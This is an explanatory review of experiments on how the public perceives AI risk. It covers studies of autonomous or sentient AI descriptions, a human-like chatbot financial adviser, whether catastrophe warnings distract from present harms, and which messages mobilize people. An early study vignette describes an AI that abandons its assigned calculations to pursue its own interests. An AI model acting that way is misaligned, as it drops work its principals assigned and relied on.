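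Each description contained seven statements and a short example. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time", while its counterpart "cannot turn themselves on ever". The sentient Corion has moods and emotions that range from mild irritation to intense excitement, while its counterpart has none. In the examples, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room:

- **Autonomous:** Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead.
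- **Not autonomous:** Corion stays off until someone turns it on for a new calculation.
- **Sentient:** Corion feels intense pleasure and stays content for a long time.
- **Not sentient:** Corion feels nothing.

The autonomous Corion is slightly misaligned, since it drops its assigned task to pursue its own goal. But it does no harm and never resists correction, so it is much gentler than the disobedient robots of 2017.

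Everyone then read about Corion's working day, in which its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated how far Corion could govern itself, feel and think. They also answered questions about AI in general, including how they thought people should treat it. Two of the scales are relevant to fear, both running from 1 to 7:

- **Perceived harm** averages three items such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".
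- **Support for bans** averages three items such as support for a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Another item concerns a ban on developing sentience.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Pauketat and colleagues report Experiments 3 and 4 as shares of the variation in answers, which were converted to standard deviations here.

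| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

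### Autonomy and perceived harm

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but only slightly. In Experiment 1, it raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference.

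In Experiment 4, this figure would be only about 53 in 100. Autonomy explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in perceived harm there (partial eta squared = .003). Experiment 4 was by far the largest of the four, so its estimate is the most precise.

The descriptions were also extreme. Corion either "acts completely independently from others in the world" or can't turn itself on. No group read a neutral description, so the gap could arise because the autonomous Corion worried people, because the helpless one reassured them, or both. A typical news story about an AI agent would probably fall between the two versions and have a smaller effect.

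Autonomy didn't raise support for bans by a detectable amount in any experiment. People who saw more harm in AI supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but autonomy's effect on perceived harm was small, so any resulting effect on support for bans should be even smaller. In Experiment 1, if autonomy influenced support for bans only through perceived harm, the expected effect would be 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed effect was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. In Experiment 4, with almost six times as many people, the effect was practically zero. One story about an autonomous assistant therefore seems to change support for bans very little, if at all.

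The choice of bans may also matter, because people alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals might want stricter rules for autonomous agents without wanting a ban on enhanced humans or sentient machines. Many Americans had also already made up their minds about bans. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues found that 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI and 63 per cent banning AI smarter than humans.

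In Złotowski and colleagues' experiment, a video of autonomous robots did increase opposition to research. This may be because those robots could disobey, or because a video of machines at work is more vivid than a page of text. People may also find it easier to oppose research funding than to support a global ban.

### Three results for sentience

Describing AI as sentient raised perceived harm and support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered support for bans in Experiment 3 and changed neither in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues offer several explanations for these mixed results.

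One possible explanation is that people who read about a sentient machine assume it is also autonomous. Readers in Experiment 2 learned nothing about Corion's autonomy, but those who read about the sentient version rated it 37 points more autonomous on a scale from 0 to 100. In a pilot study, people also listed free will among the capacities they associated with sentience. In Experiments 3 and 4, readers learned whether Corion was autonomous, so they had much less to guess, and sentience no longer raised perceived harm. If this explanation is right, a headline such as "Chatbot panics" may frighten readers partly because they assume that a machine with feelings also makes its own decisions.

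Another explanation is that the text in the first three experiments explicitly named autonomy and sentience, and being asked to imagine a sentient Corion without autonomy may have clashed with readers' existing ideas. When Pauketat and colleagues removed these labels in Experiment 4, the fall in support for bans disappeared, as this explanation predicts, but the effect on perceived harm did not return.

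They also point out that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without repeating Experiment 2 in its original form. In Experiment 4, which also took place after the release, sentience did not lower support for bans.

Chance could explain much of the pattern in the results on bans. The rise in Experiment 2 and the fall in Experiment 3 were both modest, and the average effect across the three experiments, weighted by sample size, is close to zero. The assumption that machines with feelings are autonomous is a better-supported explanation for the results on harm, because there is direct evidence that readers made it.

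In Experiments 3 and 4, people who read about a sentient Corion were more likely to say that AI systems in general should be treated with respect and fairness, but they were not more afraid of AI. They were apparently willing to apply the story to other machines, although they might have found a sentient Corion too fanciful to affect their views of real AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate real AI systems alongside animals and objects. On average, people thought ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, but they gave AI systems somewhat more credit for planning and self-control.

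This fits the theory that people want to protect beings that can feel. The paper's summary, that sentience changed reactions more than autonomy on average, can mislead because only one of the seven outcomes in that average measures perceived harm, and autonomy had the more consistent effect on that one. Three of the others concern Corion's own mind, and two concern the treatment of AI.

Autonomy and sentience together didn't reliably produce the most fear either. In Experiment 3, participants perceived more harm from the Corion with both than from the Corion with neither, but the difference was barely statistically significant. In Experiment 4, no two versions differed clearly. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kitchens and Meier in which an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could only think or only feel, so the question remains open.

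### A financial adviser called David

People may react differently when a human-like machine is helping them. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly varied the chatbot's image (a photo of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156"), and its writing style (friendly or machine-like).

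After the chatbot recommended an investment, participants rated how risky it would be to follow the advice. They also rated how human-like the chatbot seemed and how much they knew about finance. Two sets of questions covered trust:

- **Cognitive trust** is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability.
- **Affective trust** comes from its apparent warmth and goodwill.

Reani and colleagues conclude that a human-like adviser lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. Their data support a weaker claim. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk in its advice. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.084 more points of perceived risk, on seven-point scales. This small rise combines two opposite tendencies:

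- Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 fewer points of perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.070.
- Among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 more points of perceived risk.

The rise of 0.154 minus the fall of 0.070 gives the overall rise of 0.084. Cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk, but not by enough to offset whatever else made a human-like adviser seem risky. Reani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems almost human may be unsettling, or that an emotional tone may sound like salesmanship.

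Financial knowledge affected the balance, as the table shows. The figures are changes in perceived risk for each extra point of human-likeness.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through cognitive trust | Apart from trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.093 | +0.042 (could be zero) |
| High | −0.060 | +0.161 |

For people who said they knew little about finance, the two tendencies roughly cancelled out, perhaps leaving a slight fall in perceived risk. Those who said they knew a lot perceived more risk overall when the adviser seemed more human-like. Novices may rely on whether the adviser seems competent because they can't judge the advice, while people who know the market can examine the recommendation itself. But the researchers measured how much people thought they knew, not their actual expertise.

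Affective trust rose strongly with human-likeness. Once the researchers allowed for cognitive trust, though, higher affective trust went with slightly higher perceived risk in some analyses and made no clear difference in others. These results give little support to the idea that people worry less about a machine because it feels familiar and friendly. Competence seems to matter more. Similarly, "precise" chatbots did at least as well as "warm" ones in Silva Luna and colleagues' experiment on trust.

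The evidence that human-likeness causes trust is also indirect. The study randomly assigned each person a chatbot design, but how human-like they found the chatbot could also depend on their existing views. Someone who already admires AI might find a chatbot both human-like and competent, whatever its name or picture. The designs changed perceived human-likeness modestly, by 0.57 points between the most and least human-like versions, mostly because of the writing style. They had no detectable effect on either kind of trust.

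That last result doesn't rule out an effect. If each point of human-likeness added 0.218 points of cognitive trust, a 0.57-point gap in human-likeness would add only about 0.12 points. With roughly 157 people in each of the eight groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. Reani and colleagues say their analysis shows associations and cannot establish that trust lowers perceived risk.

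### An AI in a story and an AI in use

The Corion experiment suggests that a machine with a mind makes people more afraid, while the David experiment suggests that a human-like machine can make them less so. Both could be true, because the researchers asked about different things. Pauketat and colleagues had participants read a story, then asked whether AI in general may harm people, including future generations. Reani and colleagues had participants use a chatbot, then asked whether it would be risky to follow one of its recommendations. Someone could trust David's choice of fund and still think that AI will do great damage in the long run.

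The two machines were also human-like in different ways. Corion chooses its own goals, while David has a name, a face and a friendly manner but only answers questions and gives advice. Kieslich and colleagues' German participants likewise felt less threatened by AI that recommends a loan decision than by AI that makes it. Seeming competent might no longer help David if it moved customers' money without asking, because customers would have to worry about what it might do next.

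Feeling in control may also matter. Reani and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kim and McGill in which human-like slot machines made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. People using a chatbot can ignore its advice or close the window, but people reading about AI's effects on future generations have no such control over those effects.

Descriptions of a machine may also have less effect on people who meet it, perhaps because they can watch what it does. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had people interact with Pepper, a human-shaped robot, in conditions meant to make it seem more or less autonomous. The conditions changed how sincere people thought the robot was but had no clear effect on other kinds of trust, which were more closely linked to people's existing attitudes towards robots.

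### Misuse, jobs and priorities

Neither the Corion experiments nor the David experiment measured concern about misuse. Like Quinnipiac's question about human survival, the perceived-harm items leave out who would be responsible, so someone thinking of terrorists could agree with them too. Autonomy could plausibly raise or lower fear of misuse. An assistant that acts alone could do more damage for a criminal, but one that chooses its own goals might refuse to help.

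Structural risk is nearly as hard to isolate in these results. Złotowski and colleagues combined threats to jobs, resources and safety in one measure, so more concern about unemployment would look the same as more concern about dangerous robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* reports the threats to jobs and safety separately, and a claim that robots could have minds changed neither. This is some evidence that people don't worry more about their jobs just because a machine might be conscious, which makes sense because a machine can replace workers without being conscious.

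These experiments also didn't ask people which risk they would put first. The half-point rise in Experiment 1 could have come equally from worry about all three kinds of risk, leaving people's priorities unchanged, or entirely from worry about misalignment, which could have moved misalignment up the ranking.

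## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

The **distraction hypothesis** is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. For example, a warning about runaway AI might make job losses or biased software seem unimportant by comparison.

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender argue that warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say the real dangers include wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography. They accuse AI companies of using dubious research about extinction to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,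 Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* raised two further objections. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. If these objections are right, warnings about misalignment could make a structural risk worse. After Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise urged people to focus on present problems.

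In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to the Nature editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everybody. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to study the risks together. His argument is about what people ought to do, which may not be possible if worrying about one danger leaves them less able to worry about another.

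### Is worry limited?

To explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a finite pool of worry, so that when one worry grows, others shrink. Research on the 2008 recession supported the idea by finding that people under economic pressure became more doubtful that climate change was real or severe.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test of whether one worry crowds out another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of four measures of the perceived seriousness of climate change stayed the same, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19. On Twitter,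 however, the share of UK posts that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-authored, found much the same in the United States, Italy and China. As people's worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. The paper concluded that attention may be limited but that there is little evidence that worry is.

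Other results are less clear. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, but the link weakened after 2020. Tweets show what people choose to say in public, so the drop could be another effect of limited attention. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

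AI risks are more closely related to one another than climate change is to a virus, so a warning about one might remind people of the rest. The general worry about AI in the Clearer Thinking survey seems to support this, but the survey only compared different people. Someone who worries about both scams and superintelligence may have done so for years, and alarming them further about superintelligence might not change how they see scams. To find out, researchers need to warn some people about superintelligence and not others, then compare how much each group worries about scams.

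### Headlines about doom, bias and benefits

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific and registered their hypotheses in advance:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
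- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone, which makes them emphasis frames.

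People then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

Hoes and Gilardi added questions about likelihood and impact in Study 2 because they realised that people might be mixing the two when they answered the capability question. In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of present harms and catastrophe about equally.

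People rated the impact of catastrophe no higher than that of present harms, which is strange because they were asked to suppose that the outcome had happened. Perhaps people who doubt a scenario also rate its impact lower, as the German public may have done with the destruction of humanity.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative values in the rows on present harms. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the 69 hypotheses the researchers registered. Without the correction, they could expect three or four false positives even if no headline had any effect.

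| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
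| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are also positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance. These results are more consistent with the view that worries about AI rise together than with the distraction hypothesis.

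The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. Its p-value just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and the fall appears where distraction is most plausible, since someone who has just read about human extinction may still expect biased software but think it matters less. The result did not recur in Study 3. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, the Study 3 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall of 0.4 is unlikely there, but a fall of 0.1 is possible. People in Study 2 also rated only one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all and could compare them.

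Hoes and Gilardi's title says that warnings do not distract, but they found only no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim. The difference is small for capability, because the Study 3 result on a 10-point scale makes a fall of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. For impact, it is still an open question whether warnings distract.

Priorities also shifted slightly. On the five-point scale in Study 3, the headlines raised the rating for catastrophe by 0.25 and the rating for present harms by 0.12, which narrowed the gap by 0.13 points but left present harms ahead. A long series of such headlines could in principle reverse the order without reducing anyone's concern about present harms, but only if each had a similar effect, and people probably learn less from later warnings than from the first.

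### What one set of headlines can't show

The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Longer warnings may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk on existential risk that included a conversation between two sides. Attendees' median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent, with the largest increase among those who had known least about the subject. But the attendees had chosen to come and the survey had no comparison group, so the same talk might have changed a typical audience's estimates much less.

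Hoes and Gilardi collected their data two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hou and colleagues' experiment, conducted in early 2026, also came before the break-in, and its danger warnings did not change expectations of job losses either. Now that readers have a real incident to think about, warnings might draw more concern away from present harms. The incident could equally make people worry more about AI hacking of every kind.

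A more basic problem is that Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis by comparing people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. Newspapers have limited space, so an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about wrongful arrests, and readers then miss what they would have learned from it. Comparing readers of catastrophe headlines with readers of present-harm headlines would measure this loss. The experiment included both groups, but the test didn't compare them.

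Hanna, Bender and Nature's editors were also worried that warnings distract regulators and companies, which surveys of the public can't measure. Legislatures can hold only so many hearings, so warnings of catastrophe could crowd out other business even if voters remain worried about all the risks. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher could compare the hearings, bills and agency budgets devoted to present harms before and after the statement.

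In Allaham and colleagues' news sample, either socioeconomic harm or misuse received the most coverage in every country. Extinction therefore did not dominate the coverage, though present harms might have received more if the press had not discussed extinction.

### Which messages move people to act

Other researchers have asked whether warnings of extinction persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that they do not and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want public pressure for rules that would reduce catastrophic risk, so they are not trying to play down extinction.

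Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures priority because it forces people to choose between messages.

Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did badly, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it did worst in every group.

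The order does not follow the three kinds of AI risk, since jobs and inequality are both structural but ranked far apart. Weapons of mass destruction are about as dreadful as a hazard can be, yet they ranked above inequality, so people weren't simply rejecting catastrophic risks. They may have found a weapon easier to picture than a machine takeover, or given priority to a danger with a human culprit.

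Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a person doubt reality, scored badly enough to lower the average for its theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might likewise have scored better, although the gap between extinction and jobs makes a complete reversal unlikely.

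People can also find a concern compelling without acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked them to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology:

- People push away reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them.
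- They engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first fits badly with the paper's other evidence. Public interest in AI regulation, the paper reports, jumped after news of teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, and those stories are about death too. The paper also praises the 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, for changing opinion and policy. Its reply to the objection that this film raises is that many viewers remembered the Second World War, but that is an argument for the third explanation.

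Research on other policy risks partly supports the third explanation. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how their own lives would go under different policies. The stories made risks feel closer than a standard description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations for the two topics tested. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but by only 0.16 for science funding. People can therefore feel closer to a risk without changing their policy views much.

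*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends mobilizing people over jobs and children, then using that pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This advice goes further than the evidence, because the study did not test whether the pressure would carry over to those measures. The paper warns that it might stop at something like age limits for chatbots. A weak result for extinction messages also does not show that extinction is unlikely, since the danger may just be hard to explain in a sentence.

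A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also put extinction last. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the organisation said that it wanted to produce evidence that campaigners could use immediately. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online post that summarises the results, the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act on an index:

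| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores against it, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Job losses came first in the American test but reached little more than half the top score in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme. Extinction scored poorly in both countries, but which concrete harm moves people most seems to depend on the country and the themes tested.

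Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This matters for a theory that explains public priorities by dread, because frightened people may worry without acting. Anger usually requires someone to blame. Consistent with this, *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, tested five AI policy messages and found that the strongest named who was responsible, what they were choosing and what to do about it. Structural risks are at a disadvantage here because no one in particular is to blame for them.

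### From concern to policy support

Even a concrete harm doesn't reliably move people to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to see either an invented politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted growth and new jobs, and a balanced version combined the two.

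The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
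| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3 |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action, but not people's willingness to sign a petition. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. The American message test relied on people's own judgment of what would make them act, so it probably overstates how many would.

The effect on demand for intervention also seems to have faded. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

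Messages about AI can lower support for regulation as well as raise it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.

Support for safety rules may not depend much on fear of catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked some questions in its June poll in several ways, and its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight held up in each version. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who rated them moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants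 supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Engagious also found that people's doubts about catastrophe could change quickly. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which convinced the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. For the August groups, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as scaremongering. The script covered jobs, data centres and harm to children before the break-in and then future catastrophe. The firm planned this order because it expected present concerns to make the later warnings more believable, which is the reverse of crowding out.

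These were small discussion groups, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script between July and August, adding an acknowledgment that the risks sound like Hollywood, so the break-in may not fully explain the different response. Even so, the change raises doubts about whether the earlier experiments still apply. Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction messages nine months before the break-in, when campaigners had no comparable incident to describe. Most people in Engagious's groups first heard of the break-in during the session, and many were horrified.
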